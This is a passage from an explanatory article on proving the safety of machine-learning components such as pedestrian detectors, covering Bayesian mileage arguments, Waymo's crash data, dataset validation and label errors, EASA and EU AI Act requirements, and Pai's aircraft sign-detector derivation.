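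Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts without useful prior knowledge and sees a system run for t hours without failure should give it even odds of lasting another t hours. To expect a billion hours at even odds, the observer has to watch the system run for a billion hours without failure. Strong prior knowledge can greatly reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion may then rest entirely on that knowledge rather than on the test. For example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more has to believe from the start that the system will run that long.

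A complete prior also requires more detail than anyone has. An engineer may be able to defend the statement "I am 90 percent sure the car meets its safety goal", but not a precise probability for every possible failure rate. The engineer has to invent the missing details, and when the data contain few or no failures, those details can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids inventing them. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a safety goal ε and a probability θ that the car meets it. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. If the test produces no deaths, this worst prior puts probability θ on a death rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above the limit p that the assessor wants to rule out. The required mileage is then approximately

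n = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − ε)

The formula is easier to follow as odds. Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but the claim is only that it is at least as safe. Being 95 percent confident in the claim means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the car meets the goal starts at 9 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is only 10 percent sure starts at 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

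| Prior probability that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs almost the same mileage as in the RAND study. In the last row, the assessor starts 95 percent sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and so can claim with 95 percent confidence, before any test driving, that it is at least as safe as they are. In the 69-million-mile case, too, most of the final confidence came from the prior.

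The method requires many more miles if people die during the test. Zhao and colleagues consider a scenario with 43 deaths and a claim that the car causes 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers. They calculate that an assessor who started 90 percent sure of the claim would need 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the RAND approach. Under the worst prior in this case, a car that meets its goal hardly ever kills anyone, so each death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

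### Where does the prior come from?

Zhao and colleagues suggest getting a strong prior from simulation or from a simple backup system. For example, a car might have a separate program that brings it to a safe stop when something goes wrong. Engineers could write this program without machine learning and check it by conventional methods. But the backup will not stop for a pedestrian it cannot detect, so the case for a strong prior depends on how the backup detects trouble.

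A company might instead point to its record. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all of n earlier projects. Someone who starts in ignorance should give the next project a probability of success of

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

To reach 90 percent, the company needs eight successes out of eight. In the car example, each success would be a vehicle that really was 100 times safer than human drivers. By the zero-failure rule, establishing this for one vehicle would take about 27 billion miles without a death. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, which Littlewood and Strigini consider optimistic.

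Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that justifying such strong priors remains an unsolved problem. The 69 million miles therefore provide only part of the evidence, and the rest has to come from somewhere else.

Later methods aim to build confidence gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a limited deployment and expands it as it accumulates safe driving. It also cites research on when safe driving before a software change can still count as evidence after it.

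### Waymo's 271 million miles

Since the RAND study, one company has driven almost as far as its 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
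|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

When Waymo announced these results in September 2026, it put the difference at 841 injury crashes. The rates imply that Waymo had about 180 such crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a gap. The third row is based on only about three crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58. A count that small is uncertain, but Waymo's true figure over this distance is unlikely to be above nine.

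The comparison has some weaknesses. Waymo raises the human drivers' injury rate to allow for an estimated 32 percent of crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be roughly three-quarters lower. The company also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that outside analysts also point out that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that US law requires the company to file, and anyone can download the data.

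Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would only just approach 95 percent confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. If Waymo's true rate were 80 percent below the national one, it would need to drive about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing any reduction. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine learning, still describes mileage as an impractical way to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophic events.

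The evidence also came too late to decide whether the first driverless taxi was safe enough, because Waymo accumulated most of this distance by running a taxi service. Waymo says that a separate safety case supports the decision to release each version, and that it uses the crash data to check that process afterwards. The data combine many software versions, so they are weaker evidence about the newest one.

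They also describe the whole car with its several sensors, along with the remote staff who can help in unusual situations, so they give no miss rate for the pedestrian detector.

### A statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require companies to control risk without specifying how much risk is acceptable. They want a public authority to set a maximum failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. Before release, the developer would have to show by sampling that the system's failure rate stays below that maximum.

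The sampling starts from an image that the model classifies correctly. Software makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or sensor noise, and records the model's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the software can use that curve to estimate how often an alteration would make the model fail. It repeats this for many images, averages the results, and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average.

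Levy and Perl apply this to an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They present the example as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. There are good reasons to doubt that the method could deliver one at this level. For a margin of error t, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(1 / (1 − c)) / (2t²)

images. Even if the limit applied to each image instead of each hour, a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion images. The zero-failure rule needs 4.6 billion.

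The estimate from the bell curve is also doubtful. A probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average, and a modest sample contains almost no information about whether the curve still fits that far out. In earlier tests on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the estimates came within 1 percent of the exact answers. That is good accuracy for common failures, but an error of a thousandth of a percentage point is 10,000 times larger than a target of one in a billion.

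A more basic problem for pedestrian detection is that the procedure starts from images the model gets right, so a person with an umbrella whom the detector misses in the original image never enters the calculation. The resulting certificate would describe how well correct answers hold up under certain disturbances. Levy and Perl do say that it would not cover inputs outside the specified conditions.

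Their distinction between the political question of how many failures society should accept and the technical question of how many a system produces is still useful. Setting the limit publicly before the test prevents a developer from choosing whichever limit the system happens to meet.

### The case for modest targets

Many safety claims don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, according to Littlewood. Under the zero-failure rule, supporting that claim at 99 percent confidence takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. This is feasible, and engineers ran extensive statistical tests of the software after the station received its licence.

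Zhao and colleagues give a similar example for learned systems. A robot vehicle that inspects offshore rigs might need a failure rate below one in 1,000 miles. The classical calculation requires about 3,000 miles without a failure, but an assessor with a well-founded strong prior would need fewer than 1,000.

Even a rough number can change what engineers decide to improve. Ashmore, who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, imagines a system that fails if part C fails, or if a piece of software and its mechanical backup both fail. Part C has a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and the backup has one of 1 in 100. If engineers assume that the software almost never fails, part C looks like the main danger. But if they can justify only 1 in 100 for the software, and the two failures are independent, the software and backup will both fail 1 time in 10,000, ten times as often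 as part C. The engineers should then work on the software and its backup first.

Testing conventional software at this level can be quick. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests a second on one processor core, including the time to check the answers. At that speed, the 4.6 million tests needed to support a claim of one failure in a million would take about four hours. The same claim per hour of continuous operation is much harder to support, since it would require 4.6 million hours of testing.

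For the pedestrian detector, collecting the encounters matters more than computing time. To claim that it misses fewer than one person in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, with each kind of encounter as common in the sample as it is on the road. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, the sample will contain about three such encounters.

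## How do data validation and model validation differ?

Data validation checks whether the data used to train and test a model are correct, relevant and representative. Model validation checks whether the trained model behaves acceptably for its intended use. Testers who count 3,000 encounters without a miss have learned something about the pedestrian detector only if their test data are sound. Data validation would check, for example, whether the annotators failed to label any pedestrians and whether the data include wheelchair users.

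| | Data validation | Model validation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The images, their labels, and records of where and when the team collected them | One trained version of the detector |
| Question | Are the labels right? Do the images cover the operational design domain, including rare cases? Are the training and test data separate? | What does the detector do with an image, including kinds of image that the data lack? |
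| Method | Automatic checks, second annotators, counts of each condition, searches for duplicates | Tests on held-back images, altered images, simulated scenarios, trials in the car |
| Timing | Before training, and again when the data or the intended use change | After training, and again after every retraining |

Most data validation can therefore start before any model exists. Suppose the team developing the hypothetical car has recorded test drives by day and night, in dry weather and in rain.

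### Are the labels right?

The first checks are automatic. Software confirms that every file opens and has the expected resolution, and that every box lies inside its image and has a positive width and height. It can also compare one record with another. For a simple camera, a person's height in pixels is

focal length in pixels × real height / distance

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 34 metres away is 50 pixels high. If the radar log gives 34 metres but the bounding box is 500 pixels high, the person would have to be 17 metres tall, so either the distance or the box is wrong.

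Such checks catch impossible values, but they don't catch a well-formed box around a statue or a missing box around a pedestrian. Dwyer (2020), in *A Popular Self-Driving Car Dataset Is Missing Labels for Hundreds of Pedestrians*, manually checked 15,000 images from a public driving dataset and found problems in 4,986 of them.

To find mistakes that look plausible, the team can have two annotators label the same images separately. Suppose each labels 1,000 images, most of them of empty road. Each reports a pedestrian in 80 images, and 60 of those images are the same. The annotators then disagree about 40 of the 100 images in which at least one of them reported a pedestrian, even though they agree on 960 of the 1,000 images, or 96 percent.

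Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for easy agreement of this kind:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators had assigned their labels at random. Each annotator reports a pedestrian in 8 percent of images, so pₑ is 0.08² + 0.92², or about 0.85. Kappa is then about 0.73, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

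The boxes also have to be in the right place. Annotators usually compare two boxes by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover. Two boxes 40 pixels wide and 100 high, one ten pixels to the right of the other, score 3,000/5,000, or 0.6. In many benchmarks, any score above 0.5 counts as a match. At 34 metres, though, ten pixels are about a third of a metre, which could decide whether the software places a person in the car's path.

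Two annotators can also agree and both be wrong. The capture-recapture method, which SMIRK's team used on its requirements, can roughly estimate how many pedestrians both missed. If each annotator reported 80 pedestrians, 60 of them reported by both, and all 100 are real, the estimated total is 80 × 80 / 60, or about 107. That means both annotators missed about seven, and probably more, since some people are hard for everyone to see.

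Some disagreements come from unclear instructions. For example, annotators may not know whether to label a cyclist pushing a bicycle, a reflection in a shop window, or a pair of feet visible under a parked van as a pedestrian. A third annotator can settle each case, but the team also needs to write a rule and relabel the images it affects.

### Do the images cover the domain?

The next step is to count how many images show each condition in the operational design domain. Suppose the team has selected 10,000 images with one pedestrian in each. Of these, 3,000 are from the night, 2,500 show rain and 2,000 show a child. Each condition looks well covered. The full table is less reassuring:

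| Light and weather | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 4,300 | 1,000 |
| Day, rain | 1,200 | 500 |
| Night, dry | 1,700 | 500 |
| Night, rain | 800 | 0 |

The team has no image of a child in the rain at night. Counting pairs of conditions would not have revealed this gap either, since the data include 500 images of children at night, 500 of children in the rain and 800 of adults in the rain at night. If the three conditions were independent, 30 percent × 25 percent × 20 percent of the images, or 150, would show all three, so chance cannot explain having none. Perhaps the team filmed children only near schools, and never on a wet evening.

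Larger tables soon become impossible to fill. Three kinds of light, four of weather, six types of pedestrian, four distances and three degrees of concealment make 864 combinations, and 10,000 images would give each fewer than 12 on average. A team can instead require images for each of the 157 possible pairs of values, but the table above would pass that test. The hazard analysis can identify the larger combinations that matter most, such as a child in dark, wet conditions.

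Here too, the team should count people as well as images. If the 10,000 images are of 200 people, with 50 images of each, the 500 images of children in the rain show only ten children.

A dataset has good coverage if it includes every important combination of conditions, and it is representative if each combination appears about as often as it does in use. Adding 500 images of children in the rain at night would improve coverage, but it would make the dataset less representative if such encounters are rare on the road. The extra images may still help with training, since the detector needs examples to learn from. But a test set used to estimate a failure rate has to match the operational profile, or engineers have to weight its results to match.

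No software can yet do this work alone. The MLEAP consortium, made up of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, spent two years studying how to approve machine learning in aviation. Its 2024 report lists more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. The consortium tried academic methods and commercial tools on images, speech and tables of numbers. None could isolate the effect of even some of these factors, and the results for speech were not useful. Every method still needed experts to interpret its output.

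The consortium recommends starting from the operational design domain, which determines what data to collect, and then using the trained model to find what data is missing. For example, if the detector does badly on people beside parked vans, the team may need more such images. Data validation therefore starts before training and continues after it.

### Have test images leaked into the training set?

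Leakage means that information from the test set has reached the model during development. With video, this usually happens because the team splits the images at random. If each of the 200 people appears in 50 images and a random 20 percent of images go into the test set, the chance that all of one person's images end up in training is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. Almost everyone will therefore appear in both sets, in nearly identical images. If the detector finds 99 percent of people it has trained on but only 90 percent of strangers, the measured detection rate will be about 99 percent.

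Splitting the data by person fixes this, with perhaps 160 people for training and 40 for testing. The detector may still have learned the background, so splitting by road and by day as well is safer.

To search for leakage in an existing dataset, software first compares the files' digital fingerprints, which finds exact copies. Resaving an image at a different quality changes its fingerprint, so the software also looks for very similar images. People then check the records for drives that appear in both the training and test sets.

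Leakage can happen even when the training and test sets share no images, because developers who adjust a model in response to its test results are using the test set for development. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, accept that a team may evaluate several models on the test set, but warn that it must control this carefully or the results will no longer justify expecting similar performance on new data.

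### Can either check replace the other?

Even after the team has corrected every label, filled the empty cell and separated the people in the test set, the detector can learn to rely on a false cue, such as the stripes of a crossing, because most people do cross there. With a column for crossings in the coverage table, the team could see that the data make this possible, but only a test of the detector can show whether it happened.

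A good model can also change when engineers prepare it for the car. Cima and colleagues, in a report for the Swiss company Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), point out that the hardware in an aircraft usually differs from the computers on which engineers develop the model. To make a detector run faster, for example, engineers may store its numbers less precisely, which can make it miss an object that it had barely detected before. Checking the data again would not reveal this problem because the data have not changed, so the engineers have to test the version of the model that they will install.

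Good tests of the model, in turn, cannot make up for bad labels. Suppose 1,000 test images each have a yes-or-no label for whether a pedestrian is present, and 50 of the labels are wrong. The annotators tended to overlook people sitting on the kerb, and detector B has learned the same habit from its training labels:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right on the 950 correctly labelled images | 940 | 930 |
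| Truly right on the 50 mislabelled images | 45 | 20 |
| True accuracy | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| Score against the flawed labels | 94.5% | 96.0% |

B, the worse detector, scores higher on the test because it gains a point each time it repeats an annotator's mistake, while A loses a point each time it is right and the annotator was wrong. If the label errors were independent of both detectors' errors, A's score would drop to 93.65 percent and B's to 90.5 percent, so A would stay ahead. Label errors distort test results most when the model makes the same mistakes as the annotators, which is likely when the same people labelled the training and test images.

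### Label errors in well-known test sets

In the best-known study of this problem, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged examples whose label conflicted with a trained model's prediction, and paid workers then reviewed them and confirmed about half as errors. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong, and at least 6 percent in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set. These are minimum figures because the algorithm will not have flagged every error.

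The study also tested whether the errors change which model appears best. With corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 outperformed the larger ResNet-50 once the prevalence of originally mislabelled ImageNet images rose by 6 percent. One likely reason is that larger networks are better at learning the annotators' systematic mistakes. The reversal needed more errors than the test set contained, so it does not show that the published ImageNet rankings were wrong. It matters more for companies whose data are noisier than ImageNet.

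Later studies found that the problem grows as models improve, since wrong labels then account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake that a few of the best models made on a subset of ImageNet, and judged that nearly half were not mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues estimated that 6.49 percent of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test for language models, also contained errors.

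Error rates like these would undermine a numerical safety claim. At 3.3 percent, a test of 3,000 encounters would contain about 99 wrong labels, yet the test can support the claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000 only if there are no misses. Engineers can clear up many false alarms by rechecking every case in which the detector and the label disagree. This will not find people whom both the detector and the annotator missed, so engineers also need to recheck a random sample of the cases in which the two agree.

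### AMLAS and the W-shaped process

Assurance schemes for machine learning generally give data and models separate steps. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out AMLAS, a University of York method for building the safety case for a learned component. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the model, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and an argument that the evidence is good enough. SMIRK's team followed AMLAS to produce the 34 items in its safety case.

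In the data stage of AMLAS, the team sets requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then justifies its dataset against them. It also sets aside verification data, hidden from the developers during training, which testers later use to check the model against its safety requirements. For the detector, an empty cell in the coverage table would be a failure of the data stage, and relying on the stripes of a crossing would be a failure of the model. AMLAS is voluntary guidance with no legal force of its own.

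EASA, which certifies aircraft in the EU, calls its approach learning assurance. It adapts the V-model by adding a second dip for the learned component, which turns the V into a W. As Cima and colleagues describe it, the steps are:

1. Engineers set the requirements for the system and for the learned component.
2. They collect, label and process data to meet those requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
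3. They choose the performance measures, the candidate models and the training setup.
4. They train the candidates and select one, without using the test set.
5. They evaluate that one model on the test set and study its failures, which go into the safety assessment.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
7. They verify the converted model's accuracy, speed and memory use.
8. An independent check establishes whether the team used the data correctly throughout, and whether the data match the requirements.
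9. Engineers verify the complete system against its requirements.

Data validation happens both before training and near the end. The late check makes sense because teams often add, remove and relabel images between rounds of training, so the final model may not have been trained on the data approved at the start.

EASA included learning assurance in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team, and leaves more advanced automation for later. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but manufacturers can use it to prepare for an approval.

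### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers data and system performance in separate articles, both for high-risk systems. Such systems include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Article 10 covers data. The European Commission's *Article 10* page states that training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting in which the system will operate, so images from Arizona alone would be poorly suited to a car sold in Finland. Companies have to examine how they collected and labelled the data, identify gaps and work out how to fill them. They may combine datasets to meet the criteria, so one could supply images of wet nights that another lacks.

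Article 15 covers the finished system. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain that level for as long as it is in use. The article sets no minimum figure, but the company's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. A company may achieve robustness through backup systems, so the article concerns the braking function as well as the detector. Article 15 also overlaps with Article 10, because it calls for protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

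The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the law firm Cooley reports that the changes took effect on 27 July. The amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) does not change the quality criteria in Article 10, but it moves an exception for sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, into a new Article 4a. A company may use such data to look for bias in a high-risk system only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and it must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

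The amendment has a larger effect on timing. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that companies following the official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Companies therefore have no official standard yet for deciding when a dataset is "sufficiently representative".

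Even in 2028, Articles 10 and 15 will not apply directly to the pedestrian detector, because only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products such as cars and aircraft. The EU must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes the rules for those industries. The amendment added machinery to this group of products. It also lets member states permit real-world tests of such products to check them against Articles 8 to 15. The Act does apply directly to medical devices, such as a model that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, although the Commission can limit requirements where medical device law already gives equal protection.

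Aviation is the clearest example of how the requirements reach an industry indirectly. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the Act's high-risk requirements. The public had three months to comment, and a second proposal was to follow in 2026 to build the general specifications into the rules for each branch of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward those branch-specific requirements.

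In a paper for a 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA grouped robustness testing with controls on data labelling and representativeness under AI assurance. An applicant would therefore have to show that its system works safely within its declared domain and that it controlled how the data was labelled and how representative it was.

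## Why can a good test score fail to predict safety in use?

Suppose the pedestrian detector's test set contains 10,000 correctly labeled encounters with people who don't appear in the training data, and the detector finds the pedestrian in 99.15 percent of them. That score is an average over the encounters the team collected. The detection rate in use depends on the encounters the car will have, so it can be very different from the test score even if the detector never changes.

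### One detector in two cities

The failure rate in use is the sum p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …, where each p is the share of all encounters that are of one kind and each f is the miss rate for that kind. Suppose there are only two kinds of encounter, day and night. The detector misses 0.5 percent of pedestrians by day and 4 percent at night, and the company will accept a miss rate of up to 1 percent.

| | First city | Second city |
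|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters at night | 10% | 35% |
| Misses by day | 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.45% | 0.65 × 0.5% = 0.325% |
| Misses at night | 0.10 × 4% = 0.40% | 0.35 × 4% = 1.4% |
| Overall miss rate | 0.85% | 1.725% |

The detector is within the limit in the first city and well over it in the second. A test set recorded in the first city would give the 99.15 percent score and would not show the problem in the second. Even in the first city, the detector would exceed the limit if more than a seventh of encounters happened at night, and a few dark winter months might be enough to cause that.

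Engineers who have measured the day and night miss rates separately can redo the sum for any city by changing the shares, as long as those rates stay the same. If the second city has fewer street lamps, the detector may miss more than 4 percent of people there at night. The change in shares and the change in lighting are both examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use.

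Models often perform worst in rare conditions. The National Academies explain that training lowers the overall error rate partly by trading more errors on rare cases for fewer on common ones. Errors therefore increase when the rare cases become common. This often happens when a medical imaging model trained at a university hospital is used at a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

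In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) writes the same sum over individual inputs instead of kinds of encounter. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image, so for each image the chance of an error is either 0 or 1. All the randomness comes from which images the model receives. A detector's failure rate is therefore defined only for a particular place and period of use.

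### Conditions missing from the test

Suppose 0.3 percent of encounters in the first city are of kinds that the test set leaves out. The detector might find all of these people or none of them, so its overall miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.85 to 1.15 percent, and the engineers can no longer tell whether it meets the 1 percent limit. Ten times as many test images of the same kinds would not help. The 0.3 percent is also a guess, because coverage checks can only count conditions that somebody has thought of.

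According to the National Academies, a car cannot rely on slowing down for unfamiliar objects as a safeguard, because its software may not detect that they are unfamiliar. A network learns only the image features that its training task requires. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other way, the network may represent it the same way as a familiar object.

Freeway roadworks show what a rare condition can do to a system with a good record. Waymo's driverless taxis began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In the following spring, some of them drove into closed construction zones. Waymo listed the cases in a recall filing to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026):

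| Date | Place | Entries into construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2026 | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April 2026 | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |

Waymo's cars drove past signs marking a closed ramp in Phoenix and between cones in the Bay Area. Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A test of perception alone might miss the second cause, since a car could detect every cone correctly and still drive between them. The recall covered all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

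Thirteen entries is a tiny number per mile driven but could be a large number per closure. The filing does not include the closures that the cars handled correctly, so it can't be used to calculate that rate. Waymo's comparison with human drivers could not have revealed the problem because it leaves out freeways.

Twelve of the thirteen entries also came on two days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so anyone estimating a failure rate from these data should count them as closer to three independent failures than thirteen.

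### From an aircraft safety objective to an error rate per image

The same clustering problem arises within a single encounter, where consecutive images look much alike. This matters a great deal for Pai's method, which uses the allowed failure rate of an aircraft system to calculate the allowed error rate of the model inside it.

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, uses the example of an aircraft taxiing at an airport. A system uses a camera to detect No Entry signs and warns the crew if they are approaching one. The pilots are also watching for signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, and aviation guidance allows one such failure per 1,000 flight hours.

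An earlier safety assessment divided this allowance among the parts of the system. It gave the sign detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights, then halved the figure to account for an average of two signs per flight. The detector may therefore fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

The system doesn't depend on any single image. It has time to examine 12 images as it approaches a sign, a number that follows from the taxiing speed, the braking distance and the pilot's reaction time. In Pai's version, it confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of the 12. It therefore fails if the model misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the chance of failure is

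Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 7 to k = 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images are misses. The sum reaches one in 5,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 0.1, at which the system would fail about once in 20,000 approaches. In theory, then, a model that is wrong in one image out of ten can meet an objective of one failure in 5,000.

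The next step is to decide how many images are enough to check the model. Pai distinguishes the generalization error, which is the model's error rate on new inputs as they occur in use, from its error rate on the training data. The difference between them is the generalization gap. A model that has memorised its training images has a large gap. Since nobody can observe the generalization error directly, engineers estimate it from a test set, and Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far the estimate may be off:

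n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true error rates, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to one in 1,000. These values require 26,393 independent samples. Halving ε would quadruple that number.

Pai suggests that the same calculation can give sizes for both the training and test sets. The calculation is sound for a test set that played no part in development, but in this simple form it does not work for the training set. Training selects a model for how well it fits the training images, so a low error on those images may show only a close fit to them.

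The whole derivation needs several assumptions:

- The camera works, and the images reach the model uncorrupted and in order.
- Nothing else in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign.
- The test samples represent the conditions in which the aircraft will taxi.
- Those conditions stay stable, so that the model's error rate does not drift.
- Misses in different images are independent.

Pai acknowledges that the last of these is false, because the images come from one continuous video. Suppose we change the example so that low sun shines into the camera on 1 percent of approaches, and the model misses the sign in 90 percent of images on those approaches and 9.2 percent on the others. The overall miss rate per image is still 10 percent, so the model meets its requirement. But the system fails to confirm the sign on nearly every approach with low sun, so it fails about once in 100 approaches,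 50 times more often than the objective allows.

Pai defends the independence assumption by saying that it serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must then check the system on realistic sequences of images, against the original objective as well as the figure for single images. This is reasonable, but the hardest part of the testing remains. By the zero-failure rule, showing fewer than one failure in 5,000 approaches with 95 percent confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. The requirement of 0.1 is useful for rejecting a poor model early, but it cannot replace those approaches.

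### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Pai's requirement counts every miss equally, which is fair when every image contains a sign that the crew needs to know about. Most pedestrians that a car's camera records are in no danger from the car. Suppose two detectors each look for the same 1,000 people:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| People missed on the pavement, away from the road | 49 | 20 |
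| People missed in the car's path | 1 | 10 |
| Score | 95% | 97% |

B has the better score but misses ten times as many people the car could hit. Engineers can avoid this problem by scoring people in the car's path separately, though this leaves them far fewer cases for estimating the miss rate.

False alarms also need their own measure. A detector that correctly reports no pedestrian in 99.9 percent of empty images would still report about 36 nonexistent pedestrians an hour on an empty road, at ten images a second. Most of these reports would probably not lead to braking, because SMIRK-like systems also require a radar signal and further checks, but the score doesn't measure how many would. Pai's analysis leaves out false alarms, and Pai says this makes the requirements too optimistic.

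In a well-known medical example, the measure was misleading and the setting changed. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic itself reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) retrospectively compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Of these stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63.

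At the alert level the hospital used, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. Doctors would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 percent of the total. An alert could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, but the model flagged only 183 of them.

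That study describes an old version, which Epic has since revised. Later work at Michigan found a further weakness in how people had measured such models. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues separated the predictions the Epic model made before doctors began to suspect sepsis from those it made afterwards. The earlier predictions hardly distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients. A doctor's order for a blood test is a sign of suspicion, so a model can score well by detecting what the doctor already suspects. An early warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor suspects sepsis, and a score averaged over the whole hospital stay does not show whether it did.

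### Equal scores, different behaviour

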